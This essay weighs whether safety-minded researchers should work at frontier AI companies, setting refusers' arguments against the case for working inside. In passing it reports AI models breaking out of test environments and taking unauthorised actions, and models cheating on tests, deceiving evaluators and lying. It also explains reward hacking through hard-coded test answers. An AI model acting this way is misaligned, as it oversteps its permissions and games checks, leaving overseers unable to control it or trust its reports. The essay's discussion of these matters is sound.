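# Should safety-minded researchers withhold help from work that advances AI capabilities?

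## What a researcher can withhold, and why the question arises

Many AI safety researchers believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The organisations that build the most capable AI systems want to hire these researchers, use their findings and hear their advice. Whether the researchers should help, and with what, has been disputed for several years.

A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI above 10% might be offered a post on the safety team of a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind). There she could study models that outsiders never see. Her work would probably also make the company's products more reliable and so easier to sell, and some people would take her presence as a sign that the company is run responsibly. If she declined, the company would probably offer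 the post to someone else.

A researcher's estimate of the risk does not determine what she should do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He was writing in support of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned over the same danger, but Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic. Their jobs may partly explain the difference, since Coxon worked on how to train AI models and Hubinger works on making them behave well.

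### The terms of the dispute

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, such as write software, prove theorems or find security flaws in a computer network. Alignment is the task of getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A system can be highly capable but badly aligned. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, pointed to models from several developers that had broken out of their test environments and into the computers of real companies, though nobody had asked them to. According to Nolan, Marks added that researchers have no reliable way to align such systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

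Capability-relevant work is any work that makes AI systems more capable or brings more capable ones sooner, whether or not that is its aim. This deliberately wide definition includes both the engineer who finds a cheaper way to train a large model and the fundraiser who raises the money for the training. In its review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in August 2024), the careers charity 80,000 Hours judges that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies speed up progress in one of these ways.

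Speed matters because the sooner AI matches or exceeds humans at most work, the less time people have to solve alignment and pass laws. Estimates of how long this will take are called timelines. But 80,000 Hours also points out that if research slows now while the world's stock of computing power keeps growing, progress could later come in a faster jump. Researchers would then have less time to work with models that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. So a month's delay today may be worth more or less than a month's delay later.

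The last term, counterfactual effect, means the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If our researcher declines and the company hires someone who does the same job nine-tenths as well, her refusal removes a tenth of the work. The effect of her refusal also includes whatever she does with her time instead. Her replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work, is much harder to estimate than this invented fraction suggests.

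### Five things to give or refuse

A person can give an AI company at least five different things, although a job offer makes the choice to help look like a single yes or no.

The plainest form of help is labour, meaning hours worked under the company's direction. Research results, which include ideas, methods and code, can reach a company without any contract, because a published paper is open to every developer, careful or careless. Private advice is what a person tells an organisation's leaders or staff out of public view, for instance that a plan looks dangerous or that a line of research looks promising. Money may come as an investment, a donation or a subscription fee. A researcher with a reputation for caution can also help a company by endorsing it. She does this when she joins the company, praises it or appears beside it, because each of these signals, whether or not she intends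 it, that she judges the company's conduct acceptable.

Until recently few people could put money directly into a frontier company that existed to build AI. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to DMNews (2026), in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy them or decline to. (Someone who buys on the exchange pays the previous holder and not Anthropic, so the help to the company is indirect.)

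Some researchers give one of these contributions while withholding another. Hubinger works for Anthropic but says publicly that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human. He withholds only part of his approval, since he also wrote that he believes Anthropic is trying its best, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Joe Benton withdrew his labour from Anthropic but kept working on the same danger. He left the company's safety team in August 2026 and, as he explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), arranged to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe the companies' systems are.

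A researcher can also work for a company but withhold a particular result from it. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects expert answers to the question of whether safety-minded people should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. One contributor thinks such a job at a large company can be worthwhile, but says that an employee who found an insight that would bring human-level AI six months closer should probably keep it from the employer.

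OpenAI's old severance terms show that a company may want a person's silence even after it no longer wants their work. 80,000 Hours recounts that before May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or even mentioning that the agreements existed. Staff who refused risked losing their equity. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry.

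The five also differ in how scarce they are. One saver who declines to buy shares makes no noticeable difference to an $81 billion offering. Skilled labour is scarcer. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that company leaders fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. If he is right, a researcher's time and good opinion are worth more to a company than most sums she could offer.

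### Why safety work and capability work overlap

A single piece of research often advances both safety and capabilities, which makes it hard for researchers to compromise by helping only with safety.

Safety research can improve capabilities as a by-product, an effect called capability spillover. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People mark which of two answers from a language model they prefer. Researchers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The method made models easier to control, and many researchers count it as an alignment technique. It also made them far more useful to ordinary customers, which drew in users and investment. 80,000 Hours says that the method has arguably sped up the whole field, and that it is very controversial which alignment research has lowered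 the risk on balance and which has raised it.

How much the example shows is debatable. One contributor to the 80,000 Hours collection points out that aligning a language model makes it more useful without greatly improving the underlying model's understanding of the world, which many researchers see as a main source of danger. On this view, the spillover comes mostly through money and attention. Another contributor worries that even a pure gain in safety may encourage a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

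Which kinds of work advance capabilities also changes over time. In its 2024 revision, 80,000 Hours described work on a model after its main training run, such as fine-tuning, as less likely to speed up the arrival of very powerful AI than work on making models larger. Much of the progress since then has come from that later stage. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, lists reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, among the techniques behind the recent rapid gains. A researcher who chose her specialism in 2024 because it seemed unlikely to advance capabilities might choose differently today.

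People at the start of their careers may also face this question, years before anyone offers them a job on a safety team, because many of the jobs where they could learn enough about AI to contribute to safety also advance capabilities.

### The industry in late 2026

AI companies now warn that their own product could be catastrophic, yet they continue to build it. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. That warning alone is weak evidence, because companies about to go public routinely list everything that might go wrong. But leaders at these companies have said similar things when securities law didn't require it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, a figure that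 Wiblin cites. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Axios noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, only days before. OpenAI told reporters that same week that it was already training a significantly stronger model.

Employees are concerned too. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. By late November, Mills reported, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some wanted training to stop altogether. Her account relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how large a share of the staff she means by "many".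 OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

In Nolan's report, Marks says they carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would get there first. Anthropic's founders gave investors a more hopeful reason, Mint reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The US government is not pressing them to stop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the country could not pause because China would not.

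As a result, the frontier companies employ many of the people who fear the technology most. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

### How far informed people disagree

The 80,000 Hours collection is the fullest record of the disagreement. The charity asked the 22 people it thought best informed on the question to summarize their positions, choosing them partly because it knew their views differed. Eleven answered, and 80,000 Hours published their answers anonymously and in full, with light edits. The answers date from before June 2023, when the charity first published the career review that draws on them. They were probably written before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, because one contributor refers to it as a future model.

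On a rough reading, four of the eleven contributors oppose capability-relevant jobs by default, five are open to them or to some mixed kinds of research under certain conditions, and two say it depends too much on the case for a general answer. This is not a representative poll, because 80,000 Hours selected for variety and half of the people it approached did not reply. Anonymity may also have made the contributors franker, but it hides which of them were employed by the companies under discussion.

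The collection is more useful for showing where contributors disagree. Two of those most relaxed about such jobs still say they wish the companies would slow down, or that speeding up capabilities is bad, all else being equal. They disagree with the strictest contributors about how much one employee speeds up progress and what that employee can gain in exchange. Several contributors who disagree about taking a job agree that it matters a great deal whether capability advances become public.

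These exchanges and the later debate produced three main answers. The first is to refuse to help. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who now runs a safety non-profit, gave this answer its current form in October 2026. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he asked safety-minded staff to quit, while acknowledging that there are real reasons to stay. The second is to work inside the companies, where the models, the computing power and the decisions are. The third is to do the research, including research that advances capabilities, but keep it among a small group who can be trusted not to spread it.

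Which answer looks best depends partly on whether a refusal changes what a company builds or only who builds it, and on whether cautious employees change their company before working there changes their own views. Both are hard to establish. The answer also depends on a moral question that such facts can't settle, which is whether it is wrong to join a harmful project even when joining would do more good than staying out. Two situations are difficult on any of the three views. In the first, an organisation means well but nobody can yet tell whether its technical direction is safe. In the second, a researcher helps a company only in private, and the public learns of the help and takes it for approval.

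## The case for refusing to take part

Some people argue that a safety-minded researcher should not work for a frontier AI company at all. They say that no company knows how to align an AI that is more capable than people, and that most work at these companies brings such an AI sooner. They conclude that anyone who joins shortens the time left to solve the problem, and that the harm from this will usually exceed whatever good she can do there.

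In 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a mass-market product, people who held this view asked AI companies to halt capability work or at least stop publishing it. By 2025 they were also addressing employees and job-seekers directly. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told staff who had joined a frontier company to protect the world that they should quit, and compared them to a supervillain's henchmen. Elmore directs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

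Others would allow exceptions. One contributor to the 80,000 Hours collection thinks the harm of hastening AI far outweighs any benefit from keeping up with the research or influencing colleagues, but would allow some capability research that a careful team keeps strictly private. Another would accept a job at an AI company that stays behind the frontier, keeps its research and code closed, and doesn't inspire new people to enter the field. Otherwise, this contributor advises, "Make sure your work isn't contributing to humanity's destruction of humanity, or don't work."

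### Can anyone align a superhuman AI?

Few people inside the companies claim to have solved this. Nolan reported that Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, thinks the company lacks a plan for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. His admission is good evidence for the refusers' premise because it reflects badly on his own employer.

People disagree much more about how far away a solution is. Hubinger himself wrote, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that most current language models seem pretty well aligned to him. Similarly, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models do better on several measures of alignment, including how well they follow their written specifications, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful. He argued in *Alignment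 is not solved* (January 2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but he also told readers that somebody still has to do the work, as quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

A refuser can accept most of this. Her argument allows that alignment is solvable, as long as the solution is likely to come later than the AI that needs it. She also cares who decides that a solution is good enough. The first 80,000 Hours contributor argues that humanity can't coordinate well enough to stop the most mistakenly optimistic developer. If five companies each judge the safety of their own systems, the result depends on the most overconfident company. Even a company that tries hard to align its AI may be the most overconfident, because in this contributor's view it is much harder to notice that a system would be unsafe than to try to make it safe.

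Refusers therefore ask whether a company would notice that its methods were failing and stop. In 2025 some of them said that every major company failed this test. The record since then is more mixed. After their models took unauthorised actions during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated, according to Nolan, though both were also reportedly working on more powerful models. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". So these companies can stop for a while after an accident, but it is still unclear whether they would stop for a danger that hadn't yet caused one. This matters to refusers because, in their worst case, there would be no chance to correct the mistake afterwards.

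### Why they distrust safety work too

Many applicants say they would join only to do safety research, not to work on capabilities. Refusers think these applicants misjudge how companies use both the results of safety research and the reassurance it provides.

The results of safety research often help improve the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the familiar example, but refusers see the same problem elsewhere. Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise stronger AI systems, depends on building assistants at least as good as human researchers before anyone has solved alignment. A test for dangerous skills gives engineers a score to raise. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help them make the next model cheaper to run. Refusers also expect commercial pressure to favour safety projects that help the next release, so a researcher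 with a different agenda would gradually lose support for it.

Refusers argue that even sincere safety work reassures people and so gives a company an excuse to continue scaling. A safety team, a published framework and a run of good papers let executives tell regulators, customers and their own staff that the danger is under control. The papers may be honest and can fix the faults people notice in today's models, yet leave the hard problem unsolved. One of the 80,000 Hours contributors most relaxed about capability-relevant jobs concedes part of this, noting that a real gain in safety can do harm if it hides evidence of later trouble. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic now do something like what the refusers describe, using a finding about alignment as an argument for building the next model. Nolan reports that they deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability, on the ground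 that more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better.

The claim that safety work permits scaling is in tension with another claim refusers make, that competition drives the companies forward whatever their safety teams find. If competition has that effect, the scaling would happen without the safety work. But if a company would slow down without reassuring results, then its leaders do respond to evidence about safety, which is a reason to want good researchers there.

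Elmore's version mostly avoids this problem. When a reader asked what would happen if all the safety-minded staff left, she replied that almost nothing would change at the companies. She expects the benefit to come outside them. In her account, people stay quiet about the danger because they have signed non-disclosure agreements, hope to be hired, want to cooperate with staff or defer to friends who work there. If they left, they could push for regulation without hedging. On this view, safety teams do more harm by weakening opposition to the companies than by giving executives an excuse.

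The evidence for such silence is mixed. The reader who questioned Elmore thought that people seeking jobs in AI policy feel more pressure to hold back than people who deal with the companies, and that a job at a company gives a critic expertise and a better platform. The July letter also showed that staff would criticise the pace of development in public, at least in large numbers. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling that pace. Their request is milder than anything Elmore wants, but they didn't have to resign to make it.

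### Serial time and parallel time

Refusers want to protect the time available for alignment research mainly because of the kind of work they think it needs.

Some research is parallel, meaning more people can finish it sooner. If a team has 10,000 conversations in which a model may have lied, a hundred readers can read them about a hundred times as fast as one. Other research is serial, meaning each step needs the result of the one before. A mathematician can't simplify a theory that nobody has invented yet, and hiring a hundred more mathematicians doesn't change the order of the steps.

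Refusers argue that progress in alignment is limited by steps that have to happen one after another. Researchers still lack good concepts for describing how a mind comes to pursue a goal, and it is hard to divide a problem among many people when nobody can state it properly. In parts of mathematics and physics, progress came only when people who had grown up with a flawed framework became able to replace it. If alignment needs a few such replacements, more money and talent in the final years won't make up for the years lost earlier.

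This is why they reject a common defence of mixed research, that a project is worthwhile because it advances alignment more than capabilities. A larger gain in alignment doesn't necessarily make up for a smaller gain in capabilities. The project may complete hundreds of years' worth of work that other people could have done in parallel later, but use up a year needed for work that has to be done in sequence, and nobody can replace that year.

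The first 80,000 Hours contributor gives a hypothetical example. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without an advanced AI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has 5 years after the AI arrives before somebody destroys the world with it. The contributor concludes that people should start now and that faster progress in capabilities doesn't help. If we assume that research proceeds at a steady rate, we can calculate more exactly how much harm faster progress does.

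Researchers solve a twentieth of the problem each year without the AI and a tenth with it, so they solve half the problem in the last 5 years, when they have the AI. The other half takes them 10 years without it, so the AI must arrive no sooner than year 10 for them to finish. If it arrives in year 8 instead, a tenth of the problem will be unsolved when time runs out, a twentieth for each year of acceleration.

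In general, if the problem takes A years without the AI and B years with it, and humanity has W years after the AI arrives, then the earliest safe arrival is year A × (1 − W/B). The answer moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Years needed without the AI | Years needed with it | Years available after it arrives | Earliest safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5 | year 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | year 16 |
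| 20 | 20 (the AI is no help) | 5 | year 15 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | now |

The last row is roughly what the companies expect to happen if their plans work. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope more powerful models will work out how to build safer ones. If AI cuts the work from 20 years to 5, nobody needs a head start and acceleration does no harm. Refusers reply that people would then have to rely on an AI's alignment research before they had aligned the AI. Most of the disagreement about serial time is over the number in the second column, which neither side can measure.

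The example also treats the deadline as known, but nobody knows when it is. A small delay therefore raises the chance of success slightly. If the earliest safe date were equally likely to fall anywhere in a 20-year span, and the AI were due within that span, a month's delay would raise the chance of being ready by 1 in 240. That would be a large effect for one person to have, but a single refusal would delay AI by far less than a month, and not at all if the company hired someone equally good.

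### Two weak points

The serial argument is weaker if researchers need new models to learn what alignment requires. In 2022, refusers thought researchers mostly didn't need them, because they already had plenty of systems they didn't understand and building more would only add to that number. The contributor with the 20-year example grants that people who want more capable models to study are "not entirely wrong", but thinks getting those models uses up a scarce resource.

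Events since then have strengthened the other side's case and made it hard to argue that researchers learn little from new models. Leike points out that in some theories of how AI could go wrong, models become deceptive as they learn to pursue goals through reinforcement learning. Nobody could be sure beforehand whether researchers would manage to align language models while scaling up that kind of training. Early models trained heavily in this way behaved worryingly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. Researchers with only the models of 2022 could have predicted such behaviour, but they couldn't have studied it in these systems or tested remedies on them.

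Refusers can still make a narrower claim about what capability work teaches. New models have taught researchers a good deal about models of roughly the same kind, but it is unclear how much of that will carry over to systems whose work people can no longer check. Hubinger's position fits this claim, since he thinks that current models are mostly fine and that the hard part is still to come. If he is right, a refuser can admit that capability work produces useful lessons and still doubt that they are the ones needed for the hard part.

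The assumption that delay is always good is easier to challenge. The worked example fixes the period after the AI arrives at 5 years, but what people do now may change its length. Another 80,000 Hours contributor thinks that heavier spending on large models today could lengthen it by making any later jump less sudden. In the example, bringing the AI forward by a year loses a twentieth of the solution, which six extra months of work with the AI would recover. So acceleration is a net gain if each year of it lengthens the later period by more than six months.

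That is doubtful. The same contributor notes that some of the extra spending would probably go into research that brings dangerous AI closer, and that not all alignment research needs the most capable models. Refusers add that the final period is likely to stay short whatever anyone does now, because rivals make the same discoveries, secrets leak and somebody always believes it is safe to continue.

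Delay also changes who builds the technology. Another contributor lists having fewer developers in the race at the critical moment as a benefit of shorter timelines, and says that more time could help or harm international politics. If a two-year delay let ten more companies catch up, the most overconfident developer would probably be more overconfident than in a smaller field. This objection relies on the refusers' own reasoning. It doesn't show that acceleration is good, but it means a delay without limits on new entrants could be worth less than the simple arithmetic suggests.

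Some researchers who refuse to take part want AI development paused only until people understand alignment better. They think that never building advanced AI would mean losing most of what the future could offer.

### Whistleblowing, steering and experience

A researcher might accept all of this and still think her own case is an exception. Refusers have answers to three common reasons for thinking so.

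A safety-minded researcher might join an AI company hoping to raise the alarm if she saw something terrible. Refusers sympathize but doubt that a new employee could do it. Companies will probably reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, some of whom already say in private that they would speak out. She could also raise the alarm only once, because a company that can't legally dismiss a whistleblower can still move her away from the important work. That gives her a reason to wait for better evidence, perhaps for too long. There may never be one decisive piece of evidence, and it is hard to know what an insider could reveal that would move lawmakers if what is already public hasn't.

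The events of September 2026 partly support this. Hubinger and Marks got attention for backing Coxon, but they lead teams, and they disclosed their own assessment of the risk. They also kept their jobs, at least at first, so speaking out doesn't have to be a single, final act.

The second hope is to steer the company. To do that, a researcher would have to reach an influential position, keep her own judgement on the way up, push the organisation against its financial interest and then withstand the reaction. Refusers think the people best placed to do this have already tried, above all at OpenAI, and that many of them left. In 2016 Elmore thought safety-minded people should, on balance, join OpenAI, because AI companies were small and newcomers could still shape their culture. She changed her mind around the release of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and were racing each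 other. Her rule against joining is therefore about large companies under commercial pressure, and wouldn't automatically apply to a small new one.

Even some people who are open to these jobs share her doubt about junior staff. One 80,000 Hours contributor would favour taking a capability-relevant job to lobby for safety work if the position was very senior, but would oppose it if the position was junior.

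Another argument for taking part is that it gives researchers experience. Refusers reply that anyone whom a frontier company would hire as a machine learning researcher can probably do good research elsewhere already, and that the companies, with their high turnover and shifting teams, offer little mentoring. This is the least convincing of the three replies. It may hold for an established researcher, but it hardly applies to a recent graduate who wants to learn how to train large models. Another contributor thinks that for junior staff the value of the skills probably exceeds the harm of the work, even on fairly pessimistic views of capability research. Refusers have offered no estimate of their own.

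### Refusal as a norm

If a company can replace any individual, the case for refusing has to rest on more than one person's output, and refusers say it does. The contributor with the 20-year example argues that if conscientious people all declined capabilities work until there was a better plan for alignment, they would have a good influence on the field's culture, and that each one who takes such a job weakens that influence.

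A norm against working at AI companies would change how other people see those jobs. When respected researchers take posts at a company, a student deciding where to apply learns that thoughtful people consider it acceptable to work there. If they visibly stayed away, she would learn the opposite, and so would journalists and legislators. The norm is also simple, because anyone can check whether a person has left a company, whereas someone who stays can more easily make excuses, and it is much harder to check whether they have refused harmful tasks, argued with management and given away their salary.

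Elmore puts more weight on public disapproval than on any technical result. She doesn't believe that science will solve alignment in time, so she wants the public to see it as wrong to train ever larger models before anyone knows that they will be safe. Her critic replied that agreement on that scale is practically impossible without a scientific consensus, a public scare or much better tools for coordination. Elmore pointed to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. The critic answered that those were easier to achieve, because AI is a hugely valuable commercial technology as well as a military one.

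Norms also need enforcing, and a movement that does this by criticising its allies may make its position clearer but lose members. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira asked Elmore whether campaigners should publicly shame people who join the companies. The people Elmore criticised in the interview included Shapira himself and two writers who have warned for years that AI could kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz.

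A more cautious design would spare the first person to refuse from acting alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that staff pledge to walk away from the work if at least a set number of employees at every frontier company sign the same pledge. The first step would be a survey to find out whether they would sign any version of it. Such a pledge would address the worry that a careful company loses its best people while a careless rival keeps going. Its weakness is that too few signatures at one company would release everyone else. Someone who refuses unconditionally doesn't have this problem, because she thinks any delay helps whether or not others follow.

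No one has measured how strongly refusals influence other people's choices, so for now the claim that they do rests on plausible reasoning about how professions form their standards.

### What to do instead

Refusing would achieve little if the researcher then did nothing with the time. In the worked example, a year of delay produces a twentieth of the solution only because people spend that year working on the problem.

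Refusers mostly direct people towards policy and the technical work it needs, such as ways to verify that a country is keeping to an agreement on AI. They think a crisis, real or perceived, could suddenly make governments willing to act, and that someone should have detailed proposals ready by then. The organisations they suggest include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND, government AI institutes and the AI Futures Project. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers don't think anyone can prevent superintelligence altogether.

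People who aren't refusers also think political effort could make a large difference. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research has written that the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. This is one researcher's judgement and depends on both conditions, but it suggests that someone who leaves a company for policy work isn't necessarily giving up the more useful job.

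Some refusers recommend that researchers who would rather keep doing machine learning work at independent organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood. This advice is in tension with their own warning about safety work, because METR and Apollo test models for dangerous abilities, and developers can use such tests as targets no matter who designs them. An outside evaluator is freer to publish bad news, and no company can order her to help with the next release, but she still can't control what developers do with her results.

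## The case for working inside the companies

For someone who fears AI, much of the attraction of working at an AI company is that people inside it decide how to train a model and whether to release it. An outside evaluator can publish a worrying test result but doesn't make those decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, defended working inside AI companies at length in July 2025 in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in November 2025 why he was about to join the same company, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

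Both men had worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds AI safety research and is the largest donor to 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial interest in the company. He told listeners to judge his arguments rather than trust him. Both say they would like the world to build AI more slowly.

### Work that needs a frontier company

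Karnofsky's central claim is that a company can reduce some of the risk only if it competes at the frontier. Such a company can develop a safety measure until it is cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can attract better recruits by behaving responsibly, which pushes rivals to behave better too. It can also tell the world how its models act in tests and in ordinary use, which helps even if no rival changes anything. When he discusses these steps, he makes the more modest claim that the company with the most powerful or most popular models is much better placed to take them.

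His favourite of these is making safety cheap. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, an Anthropic method that makes it much harder to get around a model's safeguards. Engineers first had to make the method work, then did more work to make it practical enough for another company to adopt. He compares this to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal. He also draws on his time funding animal welfare campaigns. Food companies readily pledged to buy only cage-free eggs because the change cost them little, and he thinks they have kept perhaps half of those pledges or more.

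Some evidence suggests that safety practices spread in this way. 80,000 Hours says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published policy on the safeguards it will have in place as its models grow more capable, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year. But policy documents are among the easiest things to copy, and we can't tell from their spread how much they lowered the risk. The technique that spread furthest is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Karnofsky acknowledges that some people see its popularity as proof that it was a commercial innovation all along.

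Researchers who refuse to help can object that the most reckless developer will determine the outcome whatever the careful ones do. When Rob Wiblin put a version of this to Karnofsky in the interview, Karnofsky answered that the side with more resources usually wins. Police, for example, work under far more constraints than criminals, yet most societies keep the rule of law. If the three leading companies take even moderate precautions, their AI systems will run most of the economy and can help detect and stop a dangerous system built by somebody else. He thinks this should work out more often than not. His reply depends on the careful companies being ahead, and he said there would be a problem if they weren't. It is also weaker for biological weapons, where attack may be much easier than defence.

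Karnofsky's other main point is that safety work has become concrete. In 2016, he recalls, a newcomer could do theory or try to raise awareness, with little way to tell whether either was working. By 2025 he could list 39 projects with clear goals. One deals with reward hacking, in which a model passes the test for a task without doing the task. A model asked to write an app, for instance, might write the answers the test expects into the code. Researchers can tell the model during training that such shortcuts are fine, then tell it in actual use that they aren't. The training still rewards shortcuts, but it no longer rewards the model for going against its instructions. Karnofsky says this apparently works to some extent.

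He also mentioned the worry that a model might cheat just as much but less visibly. In July 2025 he thought models were still limited enough for researchers to check for this, at least roughly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is less reassuring now. A project with a measurable result also may not bear on the hardest part of alignment, which refusers say nobody can yet state properly.

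People can do many of the 39 projects at non-profits, so the projects' concreteness doesn't by itself favour the companies. Karnofsky says several outside organisations are doing amazing work. Part of his reason for choosing Anthropic is personal. A non-profit's main advantage over a company is neutrality, and because of his marriage he wouldn't have been seen as neutral anywhere.

### Would anyone else slow down?

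The usual objection to this case is that a company competing at the frontier speeds up its rivals. Critics often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody raced. Karnofsky agrees that people in a prisoner's dilemma should hold back, just as they shouldn't litter, but he denies that AI developers are in one.

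He thinks too many of the other developers don't want to slow down at all. Some don't believe in the danger, and a few may accept it for a chance at the most successful business in history. These developers would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would be more likely to win and could hire more easily. If everyone who shares his fears left the industry at once, he expects that progress would slow slightly, the remaining developers would take over the investment and much of the talent, and the world would on balance be worse off.

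Karnofsky concedes that progress would slow if Anthropic dropped out, because fewer people would be working on capabilities, and he says he would welcome this if everything else stayed the same. He also accepts that a mass departure ten years earlier would have slowed the field more, though he doubts that anyone would have used the time well.

The argument therefore assumes that rivals' speed depends very little on what cautious people do. Karnofsky said he would look foolish if it turned out that most developers secretly wished they could slow down. Two events in 2026, the warning by OpenAI's chief scientist against scaling at full speed and the employees' letter in July, suggest that many people in the industry would like a slower pace. Even the US Treasury Secretary, who refused to pause because China wouldn't, was reasoning like someone in a prisoner's dilemma, if he meant it. Karnofsky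 had named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Chinese developers as people he didn't expect to want a slowdown, and one or two determined racers would be enough to keep the race going. Still, the field now looks more open to an agreement than he described it in 2025.

### Hardware overhang

Another reply to the charge of acceleration is that delay can also be dangerous. In its career review, 80,000 Hours makes this argument in terms of hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that has grown faster than developers have used it.

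Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power available to train a model doubles every year. Without a pause, developers train a model twice as large as today's after one year, four times as large after two, and eight times as large after three. Safety researchers can study each model before the next arrives. Now suppose that AI research stops for three years while factories keep making chips. When research resumes, developers can go straight to the model that is eight times as large. If that model is the first dangerous one, researchers will have missed the chance to study the two models most like it that were still safe to study.

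In this extreme case the delay gains no time, because the largest model arrives after three years either way. In practice, capabilities also depend on better training methods, and a halt in research would hold those back. So a real delay would probably gain some time and lose some warning, and which matters more depends on how much researchers learn from the models in between.

The argument also depends on chips continuing to accumulate during the delay and on somebody using the whole stock at once when the delay ends. If AI companies pay for much of the new hardware, though, a slowdown in AI would slow chip production too. An agreement that limited hardware, or that required developers to increase the size of their models in steps, would remove most of the danger.

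OpenAI has similarly argued that developing and releasing AI quickly is safer because society can adapt gradually. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, undermined this position by pursuing large ventures in computing hardware, which would add to the overhang. It says this casts doubt on his sincerity but does not refute the general argument.

Hardware overhang is a weak reason for one person to join a company, because the argument concerns delays across the whole field, and a single employee speeds up or slows down the field very little. The argument does weaken the refusers' assumption that any delay helps. But someone who found it convincing would have more reason to avoid a job that increases the supply of chips than to take one that makes models more powerful.

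### Access and skills

A more practical reason to work inside, according to 80,000 Hours, is that the research may go better there. A safety researcher at a frontier company may have stronger models than the public has seen, more computing power, better tools for running experiments and more capable colleagues. Someone who designs the procedure for releasing a model can talk to the people who will have to follow it.

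Access to a company's models matters most for questions that researchers can study only on the newest models. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can hide its abilities from a test needs a model that is good enough to try, while one working on a theory of how goals form may not need access at all. Findings also need to reach whoever eventually builds the dangerous system, which might be a competitor. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises against these jobs, warns that an employee who helps to find an important result in alignment may be bound by a strict agreement not to share it outside the company. Access is therefore much more useful at a company that publishes its safety research than at one that doesn't.

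The same essay also argues that one more researcher probably wouldn't improve the odds much, because making a superintelligence safe takes far more resources than making one work, and the companies spend most of theirs on making it work. That description of the imbalance seems fair. But one more person rarely changes the odds much anywhere, so it is more useful to compare what a researcher could do at one of these companies with what she could do in her next best job.

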